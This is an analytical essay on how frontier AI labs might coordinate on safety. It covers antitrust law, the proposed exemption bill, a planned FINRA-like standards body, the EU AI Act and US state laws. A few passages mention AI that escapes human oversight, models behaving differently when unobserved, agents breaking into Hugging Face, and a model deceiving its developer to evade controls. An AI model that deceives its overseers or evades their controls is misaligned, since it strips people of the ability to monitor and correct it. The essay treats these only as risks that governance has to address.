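In July 2026 employees of several leading AI companies published the statement "Pacing the Frontier", which more than 1,200 people signed. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research, but did not call for a pause, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Thinking Machines' chief scientist, John Schulman.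 But Schulman would prefer labs to design the tools voluntarily before the government steps in, which carries more legal risk than involving the government first.

Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He first proposed putting outside evaluators inside each lab, which requires no agreement between competitors. He then wanted labs in democratic countries to agree on common standards and on limits, for instance on computing power or on using AI to improve AI. Finally, he hoped to bring in other governments. He asked the US government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

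A waiver that lets labs talk to each other would not necessarily cover a limit they agree on in those talks. In September, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. The two positions are consistent if the safety talks covered tests and threats rather than the pace of development.

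#### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States. They allege that the companies agreed to slow down largely on 12 September, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis publicly endorsed Amodei's proposals. Huamani's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that they also cite the employees' statement as a sign of earlier coordination. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. They also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

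Public endorsements are weak evidence of an agreement, especially when the endorsed essay calls for legal permission first. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court required plaintiffs to allege facts that make an agreement plausible, and similar behaviour alone is not enough. The subscribers would also have to show that they received less for their money. But if the case survives a motion to dismiss, they could demand internal messages about the safety talks, which Lehane said had been going on for several weeks. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (8 November 2026) mentions the lawsuit but no ruling.

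#### Why antitrust officials oppose an exemption

Current and former officials from both parties' administrations doubt that labs need an exemption. A legal note on Mondaq collects their views. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", since large labs could use joint rules to raise their rivals' costs. His predecessor, Lina Khan, argued that existing law already covers dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, offered to meet any lab with a specific concern. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao (2026) call the request for an exemption a ruse.

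The officials are persuasive about warnings and tests, and Felstead largely agrees with them there. But the agencies can decide only how to use their own powers, so a customer can still sue over cooperation that the FTC welcomes. The officials also do not claim that a joint slowdown would be legal, and Kanter thinks labs can make safe products without one. The main disagreement is therefore about whether the law should ever let labs limit their pace together.

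### The Banks and Schiff bill

The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), introduced in July 2026 by Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would create an exemption from competition law. It would let companies share information, which is how press reports often described it. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI, provided that their only purpose was to reduce certain risks. These include foreign theft of models, help with biological weapons and AI that escapes human oversight.

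Companies that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove their good faith and their purpose. Before a joint delay, they would have to notify the Justice Department of the risk and the planned restriction. They would not need its approval or have to wait for an answer, and the bill puts no time limit on a delay. The department could ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk.

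The bill requires the government to keep the notices secret. Several labs could therefore withhold a model together, and nobody outside the companies and the government would have a right to know which danger they had cited. Secrecy may be sensible when the danger is a new way to make a pathogen, but it would also hide a weak excuse for withholding the model.

A summary of the bill from Sen. Adam Schiff's office, *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), lists price-fixing and boycotts among the conduct that stays illegal. In the bill's text, however, that rule applies only to information sharing. Labs that disguised a boycott as a joint delay would lose the bill's protection only if they failed the test of exclusive purpose.

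The best argument for the bill is that some joint delays would help the government. The administration has asked labs for a voluntary 30-day review of new models before release. A lab that offered 90 days would give its rivals a two-month advantage, so labs might not offer it unless all of them do. This example comes from a Just Security article by people at the Law Reform Institute, who drafted an earlier proposal and advised the bill's sponsors. Congress could instead require 90 days, which would raise no antitrust problem.

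Earlier in the year, senators secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). By early November, the Senate had not begun debating the bill, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

### Protection that already exists

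In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, argues that labs have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. The existing routes differ in how much they protect labs and how much the public learns.

| Route | What it covers | Protection | What the public can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal agencies' statement on cybersecurity, 2014 | Technical data about cyber threats | The agencies' opinion; private plaintiffs can still sue | The statement, but not the exchanges |
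| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, 2015 | Cyber threats and defences | Exemption from antitrust law, until 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it | Little or nothing |
| Business review letter | Any planned cooperation | The Justice Department's present intention not to sue, if it agrees | The request and the reply |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act, 1993 | Joint research and testing; standards bodies | Rule of reason; single instead of triple damages after notification | A notice of the project and its members |
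| Defense Production Act, section 708 | Agreements for national defence that the president initiates | A defence against antitrust claims | Usually the agreement, notices of meetings and most meetings |

Most of these routes fit AI imperfectly. Business reviews often take months, and Felstead suspects labs have not asked for one because the department might decline to give an opinion. The research statute excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product, so it would probably not protect a pause. Its protection for standards bodies requires openness, balanced interests, a right of appeal and decisions by consensus. That protection covers the body but not the companies taking part.

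Section 708 offers more protection, but the attorney general must find that an agreement is necessary for national defence and that nothing less restrictive would work, then report on it to Congress every year. Donald Trump has used it in his second term for munitions and nuclear energy, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Exemptions For Competitor Collaborations In The Spotlight*. A president who wanted a joint limit on AI could try using Section 708 without a new law, though no published court decision has tested how far it reaches.

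The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. The department has reportedly considered guidance on AI safety, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) contains a debate, still under way in mid-November, over whether labs needed it.

The White House Accord provides for its signatories to meet and discuss standards, but this gives them almost no legal protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about and encouraged their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that officials' approval did not make the scheme lawful, because Congress had not authorised it. The Justice Department may be reluctant to sue over meetings that the president arranged, but subscribers could still sue. If the companies later slowed down at the same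 time, plaintiffs could cite the meetings as evidence that they had an opportunity to agree.

### The law in Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that restrict competition, including limits on "technical development". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. The case shows that the Commission will punish limits on innovation even without a price agreement, although labs would be holding back a dangerous technology instead of a protective one. Companies can defend an agreement by proving that it brings benefits, gives consumers a fair share of them, restricts no more than necessary and leaves real competition. Under its 2023 guidelines, the Commission looks favourably on voluntary standards that anyone can help write.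 An American antitrust waiver would not bind the Commission, which can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

### Safeguards that also serve accountability

Lawyers advise competitors to keep any cooperation narrow, share as little commercial information as possible and watch for harm to outsiders. Open membership makes it harder to claim that an alliance is shutting out competitors, and it lets critics of the largest labs join. In *Allied Tube*, however, open membership let the steel companies pack the meeting with their own voters, so an alliance would also need a way to balance votes between groups, such as the Forest Stewardship Council's chambers.

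Published minutes can serve as evidence in court that nobody discussed prices or launch dates. The public can also use them to see which warnings the members received, provided that an editor first removes working jailbreaks. An outside chair can stop a conversation about launch plans, and can ask a lab awkward questions that its rivals avoid because they might be questioned next.

The advice that each lab should decide independently what to do is harder to reconcile with accountability. Following it protects an alliance that issues findings and lets its members decide how to respond, but such an alliance cannot make anyone comply. An alliance that fines a member, or expels one in a way that makes it lose customers, risks an antitrust claim like the one in *Radiant Burners*.

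*Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963) suggests that an alliance could punish firms with less legal risk if it had a legal duty to police its members and followed a fair procedure. The exchange had ordered its members to cut their telephone lines to a Texas broker without giving him reasons or a hearing. The Supreme Court accepted that the exchange's legal duty to police its members could justify some joint action, but only with a fair procedure. An AI alliance could write such a procedure into its own rules, but only a legislature could give it the legal duty.

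## The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

By September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly preparing a common standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, with no public supervisor and no legal power over companies that did not join. Early proposals had copied FINRA, the US brokers' self-regulator, which has a public supervisor and compulsory membership. During 2026, the leading AI companies' plans came to rely less on getting a legal duty to police members, which only a legislature can give an alliance.

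The authority was still a plan in early December. A news aggregator claimed in October that it had launched, but the three companies do not appear to have announced a launch. Most details of the design come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Other outlets have repeated their account, including Stan, which warns that it is unverified.

### How the supervisor dropped out

Mark Thomas proposed a FINRA for frontier AI in April 2026. He considered compulsory membership, industry funding and a supervising agency the model's key features. In June, Google published a framework also modeled on FINRA, although Google would be one of the companies examined.

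Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed further details in an essay on 14 July. The industry would fund the body, and independent directors would hold a majority on its board. Developers would submit their models for up to 30 days of testing before release, at first voluntarily and later as a requirement. Hassabis wanted the United States to lead the effort and preferred such a body to a new federal agency, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The plan's best-known advocate, he no longer runs a lab that would be subject to it, since he gave up running Google's AI work in August and became DeepMind's chair, The National reports.

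Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic published plans of their own around the same time. According to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*, all three men wanted independent outsiders to test frontier models before release, and a single body to set standards and certify compliance. They disagreed about how much power the US government should hold, which is a large disagreement because only a government can compel an unwilling lab to comply.

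For a few weeks, the government seemed ready to create a regulator. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering an independent body that would vet models with input from industry. Officials even drafted an executive order for a body that government and industry would run together, according to unnamed sources cited by 李.

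The plan then stalled, which 李 attributes to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who both questioned the need for more AI regulation. Stan writes that the draft failed to win enough support inside the administration. Both accounts can be true, since officials who disliked the draft could cite the opposition of two of the country's most powerful technology executives.

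Both men also had commercial reasons to object. Meta has given away open-weight models, which a testing body might want to hold back, and Nvidia sells the chips that labs use for training, so slower AI development could reduce its sales. That doesn't make their objections wrong, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had commercial reasons to support the plan.

The executive order would have had limited reach anyway. A president can use an executive order to instruct federal agencies and set conditions for companies that sell to the government, but forcing every frontier developer to join a private body would almost certainly take an act of Congress. So a lab with few government customers could have stayed out of the supervised version too.

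After the draft stalled, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government went any further, 李's sources say. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports, again citing unnamed people, that the three companies' discussions began before Amodei called for coordination on 12 September. The firmest evidence that the project exists is OpenAI's confirmation on 15 September, reported by The Straits Times, that it was working with the other two on a standards body.

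In October Donald Trump picked Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead his Super Intelligence Force, the task force that now handles the White House Accord. Clayton chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises FINRA, from 2017 to 2020. Few people would be better qualified to design a public supervisor for an AI body. But Trump has called fears about AI "a hoax" and insists that the industry can police itself, according to The National's *Donald Trump says Jay Clayton will lead AI 'super intelligence' task force* (2026).

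### What the authority would do

The authority would support outside testing of models before release and write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, according to 李. It would also turn the labs' voluntary promises into concrete standards and set the qualifications for auditors of models and labs.

Making the promises concrete could be the most useful of these jobs, because many of the promises depend on undefined words such as "severe". To define a severe biological risk, for instance, the authority could set a harmless laboratory task that resembles making a pathogen. It could call the risk severe if beginners who use the model succeed more than twice as often as beginners who use a search engine. Every member would then use the word in the same sense, and an outsider with the test results could tell whether a member had kept its promise.

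Incident reporting would have been more useful in 2026 than pre-release testing, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face came mainly from a model OpenAI never intended to release. But a lab may not want to tell a body run by its competitors about a security hole it hasn't fixed, so the staff who receive these reports would need to be able to keep them from the other members.

The authority may start certifying auditors too late to influence the labs' first choices. The six companies that signed the White House Accord agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, CNA reports. The authority's founders hope to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. The labs will therefore pick their auditors before anyone has defined the qualifications, and the authority will be under some pressure to define them in a way that suits the firms its founders have already hired.

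#### The overlap with CAISI

The founders' working group has not decided whether the authority should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this work. Some members of the group think CAISI lacks the resources for increasingly complex tests and want the authority to add more, according to 李's sources. Nobody has yet settled how the two would divide the work.

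Testing by both the authority and CAISI can catch more dangerous capabilities than testing by either alone. If each misses 20% of them, independently of the other, only 4% will get past both. The benefit disappears if the authority copies CAISI's tests, because both will then miss the same capabilities.

A lab could also rely on whichever of the two results was more favorable. If CAISI warned against releasing a model but the authority passed it, the lab could publish the authority's result and ignore CAISI's. The members could prevent this by agreeing that the stricter result counts. CAISI also has an advantage in testing for nuclear or biological dangers, because government staff can work with classified information that a private body's staff could see only with security clearances.

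The argument for a private tester is that government priorities change. CAISI was the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, when the Trump administration renamed it and changed its emphasis. A body with its own funding could keep running the same tests under any president, which would also make it easier to compare models over time.

### Who would lead it, and who would choose the directors

The working group has discussed several people for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser. They include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Donald Trump; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Joe Biden; the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice; and the investor David Friedberg. Possible scientific advisers are Beth Barnes, who founded and runs the evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher.

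All of this comes from unnamed sources, who said that the group had not formally approached some of these people and that some might no longer be under consideration. 金融界 reports that the companies did approach Krishnan about becoming chief executive. He advised the White House from January 2025 to June 2026 and was previously a partner at the venture capital firm a16z.

Krishnan, Prabhakar and Rice served three different presidents, two Republicans and a Democrat, so the founders seem to want a body that either party could accept. The scientific advisers would bring expertise, but also conflicts of interest. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, and he also advises CAISI. METR evaluates models for OpenAI and Anthropic, so Barnes might advise the body that decides whether her organisation is qualified to evaluate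 models.

A rule against all such ties would exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model. FINRA deals with this problem by reserving some board seats for industry and barring its public governors from material business with members. A conflicted adviser is also less of a concern than a conflicted director, because the adviser has no vote.

Nobody has reported who would choose the authority's directors or whether it would keep the independent majority that Hassabis proposed. Directors described as independent could still represent AI companies. On its first tax return, the Frontier Model Forum listed four directors as independent, though they almost certainly represented its member companies.

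If the three founders choose the first directors, they will naturally choose people whose judgement they trust, even if no director works for a lab. If those directors then choose their own successors, they will probably look for people who think as they do. FINRA's board also fills its own public seats, but the SEC has to approve the by-laws that define who is eligible.

Congress has used two other methods of choosing board members. When it created a board in 2002 to oversee the auditors of listed companies, it had the SEC appoint the members. When it created a private authority for horse racing in 2020, it had a nominating committee of people from outside the sport choose the candidates. The AI companies could copy the second method without a statute, for example by asking universities or national science academies to appoint the committee.

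Independent directors also need funding that the firms can't withhold. From 1977, American accountants' system of self-regulation included a Public Oversight Board. In 2000, at the SEC's request, the board planned to check whether large accounting firms were following the rules on independence from clients, but the accountants' professional body, which funded the board, refused to pay for the reviews. The board dissolved itself after the Enron scandal, and Congress gave its successor compulsory funding. An AI authority funded by three members would be at least as vulnerable, unless they committed several years' funding in advance.

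### The authority next to FINRA

The table covers the five questions about admission, votes, money, disclosure and breaches, as well as the public supervisor. Most of the information in the third and fourth columns comes from unnamed sources.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal (July) | White House plan (stalled) | Standards Authority (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who joins? | Almost every brokerage that deals with the public, by law | Volunteers at first, later every frontier developer | Not reported | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic; other members undecided |
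| Who votes? | 12 public and 10 industry governors | A board with an independent majority | Not reported, though industry would have had input | Not reported |
| Who pays? | Members | Industry | Not reported | Not reported |
| What must members disclose? | Books, records and testimony, to FINRA | Models, for up to 30 days of tests | Models, for vetting | Incidents, under rules not yet written |
| What follows a breach? | A fine, suspension or expulsion | The body could refuse to certify the developer | Not reported | Not set out |
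| Who supervises it? | The SEC | A body with US government backing | The government, as a partner | Nobody |

The authority would probably keep only one of Thomas's three features, industry funding. It would differ less from the Frontier Model Forum than its founders may hope. 李 describes the authority as the stronger of the two because it could take part directly in testing. But Microsoft and Amazon, which belong to the Forum, are not among the reported founders. One person who had worked with the Forum also told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by setting up a new organisation.

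### What is lost without compulsion

A case from November shows what compulsory membership adds. FINRA fined a brokerage $4.2 million for several failures, including approving more than 120,000 accounts without properly verifying customers' identities. Over 50 customers had submitted landscape photographs instead of identity documents. The firm consented to the fine without admitting or denying the findings, and agreed to fix the problems and hire an independent consultant, as A&O Shearman's *FINRA Fines Brokerage Firm $4.2 Million For Anti-Money Laundering, Identity Theft Prevention* (2026) recounts.

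The fine was modest, at most $35 for each of those accounts, and it came three years after the end of the rapid expansion in which most of the failures occurred. But the firm could not avoid it by resigning from FINRA, because a brokerage that leaves generally can't go on serving the public.

A member of the planned authority could leave. This puts a ceiling on any fine:

F ≤ V

F is the fine, and V is what membership is worth to the lab, including the embarrassment it avoids by staying. Suppose that the authority's certificate brings a lab an extra $40 million in profit a year, that the lab looks five years ahead, and that the embarrassment of leaving would cost it another $50 million. V is then $250 million, so the lab will pay a fine of up to that amount and resign over anything larger. If it gained $300 million from the breach, it still comes out $50 million ahead after being caught and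 paying the largest fine it would accept.

The members could raise the maximum penalty by contract. Each could place $500 million with a bank and agree to forfeit it if an arbitrator found a serious breach. A lab that resigned would still lose its deposit. This would not require a statute, although joint penalties can expose an alliance to antitrust claims. But a lab won't sign if it expects to break the rules or expects its rivals to influence the arbitrator.

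FINRA can also demand documents and testimony from its members and their staff, and can bar a person who refuses. Courts generally protect it from private lawsuits over its regulatory decisions. The authority would have only the access its members granted by contract. If it announced that a model had failed a test, the developer might sue, so a cautious board might prefer not to announce the result.

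The lack of a supervising agency would matter most when the members agreed with one another. If all three founders wanted to shorten a test from 30 days to ten, they would not need an agency's approval, though an outsider who objected could complain to the press. A similar change to a brokerage rule would first need the SEC's approval. A majority of independent directors might provide some of this oversight, but they would have no one to appeal to if the founders threatened to leave.

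#### Voluntary first, compulsory later

Hassabis's idea of starting with voluntary participation has a precedent in FINRA's history. Congress authorised private associations of brokers in 1938, and FINRA's predecessor registered with the SEC the following year. Membership was voluntary until 1983, when Congress made it compulsory for nearly all brokers.

From the beginning, however, the brokers' association had SEC supervision and legal permission for its members to refuse outsiders the trade discounts they gave one another. The planned authority would have neither. A brokerage that stayed out had to pay the same prices as the public, which was a strong reason to join. An AI authority would need a similar incentive. The most obvious one is for a government to buy AI systems only from members, but that again requires the government's help.

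A voluntary stage can also make the compulsory one less likely, because legislators who oppose regulation can point to the authority and say that the industry is already dealing with the problem. Whether this happens depends more on politics than on the authority's design. A federal safety law became more likely after large Democratic gains in the November midterm elections, according to The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'*. Amodei, who heads one of the three founding companies, asked Congress on 30 November to let the government temporarily halt the development of dangerous models, so he evidently does not expect a private authority to be enough.

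#### Why a supervisor is also a constitutional matter

If Congress made membership compulsory, a public supervisor might be legally necessary, because American courts are wary of letting private bodies exercise government power on their own. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, examines whether a FINRA for AI would survive a constitutional challenge. He also sees a practical case for a private body, since existing government systems are poorly suited to detecting the risks of frontier models or judging the labs' safeguards, according to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

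The horse-racing authority shows how much a private regulator's legality can depend on its supervisor's powers. Congress put the authority under the Federal Trade Commission, but the agency could check only whether the authority's rules were consistent with the statute. A federal appeals court struck down the arrangement for that reason in 2022. A few weeks later, Congress gave the agency the power to change the rules, and another appeals court upheld the amended law in 2023. The first court accepted the rule-making in 2024 but still objected to the authority's enforcement powers.

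A purely voluntary authority avoids this problem because it exercises no government power. But if the labs run it alone for a few years and then want Congress to make its rules binding, they would have to accept an agency that can rewrite those rules and probably also review the authority's punishments.

Graham Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, makes a similar distinction based on the history of financial regulation. He accepts that self-regulatory organisations can do a narrow job, but not that they can replace public oversight. By that standard, the planned authority could reasonably certify auditors but should not decide whether a model is too dangerous to release.

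### Would it be a moat?

Critics of the plan worry that costly tests might keep other companies out and protect the large labs that wrote the rules. Andrew Ferguson complained of the same "moat-digging" when labs sought an antitrust exemption.

An example with invented figures shows when the charge would be right. Suppose that testing one model costs $10 million, though real tests may be much cheaper, and that every developer releases two models a year. Suppose also that the industry consists of four labs with $25 billion in annual revenue, two with $1 billion, seven with $100 million, and a research institute that gives its models away.

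| Annual revenue | Cost if each developer pays for its own tests | Share of revenue | Cost if all pay the same share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 billion | $20 million | 0.08% | $68 million |
| $1 billion | $20 million | 2% | $2.7 million |
| $100 million | $20 million | 20% | $270,000 |
| None | $20 million | No revenue to pay from | Nothing |

If each developer pays for its own tests, the burden relative to revenue is 250 times as heavy for the smallest companies as for the largest. Few businesses could survive it. If a test cost $500,000 instead, the company with $100 million in revenue would pay 1%, an unwelcome expense but one it could survive. Whether small companies could bear the burden therefore depends largely on the price of a test, which the authority would influence by deciding how long the tests should be and who was qualified to run them.

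Charging every developer the same percentage of its revenue, as in the last column, removes most of the problem without exempting anybody. Testing all 14 developers costs $280 million, which is about 0.27% of their combined revenue of $102.7 billion. At that rate, each large lab pays $48 million more than its own tests cost, or about 0.2% of its revenue. FINRA already charges its members partly by revenue. Whether Google, OpenAI and Anthropic offer to pay this way would be better evidence of their motives than any statement of principle.

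#### The cost of waiting

A delay affects competition differently from a financial cost. If every developer has to wait 30 days, their relative positions stay the same, but if only members wait, a lab outside gains a month on all of them. Amodei wrote in November that a six-week delay is "very substantial" when American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and 30 days is about 70% of six weeks. An exempt developer would therefore gain from a rule that, according to the moat argument, should hurt it, at least if its models were good enough to take the members' customers.

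However, a delay would hurt a small company more than a large one, which can keep selling its previous model. A small company that spends $8 million a month and has $48 million in the bank would use up a sixth of its savings in a month without a new product.

Thirty days may also be too short. Transluce's review of OpenAI's alignment tests takes six weeks, and Apollo Research will have people at OpenAI for four months. A short test suits questions with a known method, such as whether a model can exploit a list of software flaws. Finding out whether a model behaves differently when nothing suggests it is being watched may take longer, and holding back a model for four months to find out would cost a lab far more than the fee.

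#### Open-weight developers

The authority could exclude open-weight models even if it tested them for free. For example, it could require every member to block a newly discovered jailbreak within 48 hours. A company that runs its model on its own servers could do that, but a developer whose model is already on thousands of other people's computers could not.

The rule might still be justified. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it, so testing beforehand is the only chance to catch a serious danger. That makes the case for testing stronger than for a model the developer can withdraw. Under a fair version of the rule, open-weight developers would have to pass a harder test before release but would be excused from duties that assume they still control the model. They are unlikely to get that version if they have no part in writing the rules, and 李 reports that some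 people in the industry already worry that the authority will make it hard for them to take part.

#### How far thresholds answer the charge

Defenders reply that the authority can exempt developers whose models are not at the frontier. The plan as reported would probably exempt Meta and many open-source developers from the first round of assessments. If so, the rules would at first bind almost no one except the firms that wrote them, and would be a poor way to shield those firms from competition.

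The reply depends on what the threshold measures. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a possible yardstick when he proposed that developers agree on limits they would not cross until they could understand and monitor their models better. He wanted to base these limits on perplexity, together with other measurements, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree On Development*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If the model gives the pieces that actually follow probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its perplexity is:

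(1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n)

For three pieces with probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛, the score is the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was equal to that of a choice among four equally likely options, and a better model would have a lower score.

A perplexity score leaves less room for interpretation than a phrase such as "the most advanced models". But two models' scores are comparable only if the authority tests both on the same text, measures the results in the same units, and uses text that neither model was trained on. Perplexity is also a poor guide to any particular danger. A model trained mainly on virology papers might predict ordinary prose badly and still greatly help someone make a pathogen. The authority would therefore still have to bear the cost of testing for dangerous skills.

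A threshold that moves with the frontier, so that it always covers only the few leading labs, keeps small developers exempt. But dangerous abilities get cheaper to reproduce. If training a model that can plan a serious cyberattack costs $800 million today and the cost halves each year, it would cost $100 million in three years, which many more companies could afford. The threshold would by then exempt models as dangerous as those it covered at the start.

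If the threshold stays fixed, it will continue to cover the dangerous models, but each year it will also cover more small and open-weight developers. The exemption would therefore only delay the point at which these developers owe the full fee and have to follow rules that the first members wrote without them. Dividing the costs by revenue and giving these developers votes before they cross the threshold would protect them for longer, but no account of the plan so far includes either measure.

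## How alliances compare with binding law

In July 2025 Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models. Meta must still comply with the EU's AI Act, because signing the code is only one way to do so. If the code had been an alliance's rulebook, Meta's refusal would have left it with no obligations under it, since an alliance cannot bind a company that stays out. How much this advantage of law matters depends on what the law requires and whether anybody enforces it.

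### The European Union's AI Act

The Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, took effect on 2 August 2025, though companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. A company that offers such a model in the EU must document how the model works, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the company must also test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation requirements unless their models pose systemic risk.

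The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to withdraw the model from the EU market. No AI alliance has any of these powers. The Commission can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a lab with $20 billion in annual sales, the maximum fine is $600 million. If a breach is worth $300 million to that lab, as in the earlier example, this fine deters it only if the Commission catches more than half of all breaches. The power to order a withdrawal may therefore matter more than the fine.

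The Act does not spell out how to test for systemic risk, so the Commission asked independent experts to write a code of practice that does. Nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities and civil society took part. All of them could comment on the drafts, but the companies that make the models also had their own workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained that this gave industry privileged access.

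Civil society lost at least one argument. An early draft required signatories to assess every high-risk model for large-scale discrimination, but the final compulsory list covers only weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Industry didn't get everything it wanted either, since signatories normally have to bring in outside evaluators and have two to 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on its type.

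About two dozen companies had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI by August 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta declined to sign, objecting that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Companies that don't sign have to show in another way that they comply with the Act, and can expect more questions from the Commission. Like membership of a club, signing therefore brings a benefit that outsiders don't get, but here a regulator provides it.

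### Laws in three American states

In November 2026, the US Congress was still considering several competing bills, but California, Illinois and New York had already passed laws. For California, the table below uses the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the text of a second law in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and the summary of a third in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). The Illinois dates come from Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), and the penalties come from Carahsoft, a company that sells software to governments. For New York, the information on who enforces the law comes from Davis Polk, a law firm. The penalties come from a weaker source, AlgeriaTech's *What the RAISE Act Does*, which is a news site's explainer.

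| Law | Main duties | Enforcer | Largest penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish a report with each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; protect whistleblowers | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish the same framework and reports as in California; report incidents within 72 hours | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027 |
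| Illinois, SB 315 | Publish a framework and reports; report incidents within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger; undergo a yearly outside audit | Attorney General | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| California, SB 813 | None for AI developers; the state sets criteria for designating outside verifiers | Government Operations Agency | Loss of designation | 1 January 2027; criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
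| California, AB 1405 | AI auditors must register and stay independent of the companies they audit | Government Operations Agency, which can refer cases to the Attorney General | Removal from the register | Register due by 1 January 2029 |

SB 53 requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, which was previously voluntary. The requirement applies to developers that have more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A lab that released a model that exceeded the lab's own danger thresholds, as xAI did in 2025, would now risk a penalty.

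But the lab chooses the thresholds, and SB 53 sets no minimum. A lab can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and the law can then hold it only to the weaker version.

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Loss of control of a model counts only if it kills or injures somebody. Other harm counts if it results from a catastrophic risk, one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around its controls counts if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The 15-day deadline probably didn't apply to the Medicare breach, in which nobody was hurt. Under the EU's code, a serious cybersecurity breach can count even without an injury.

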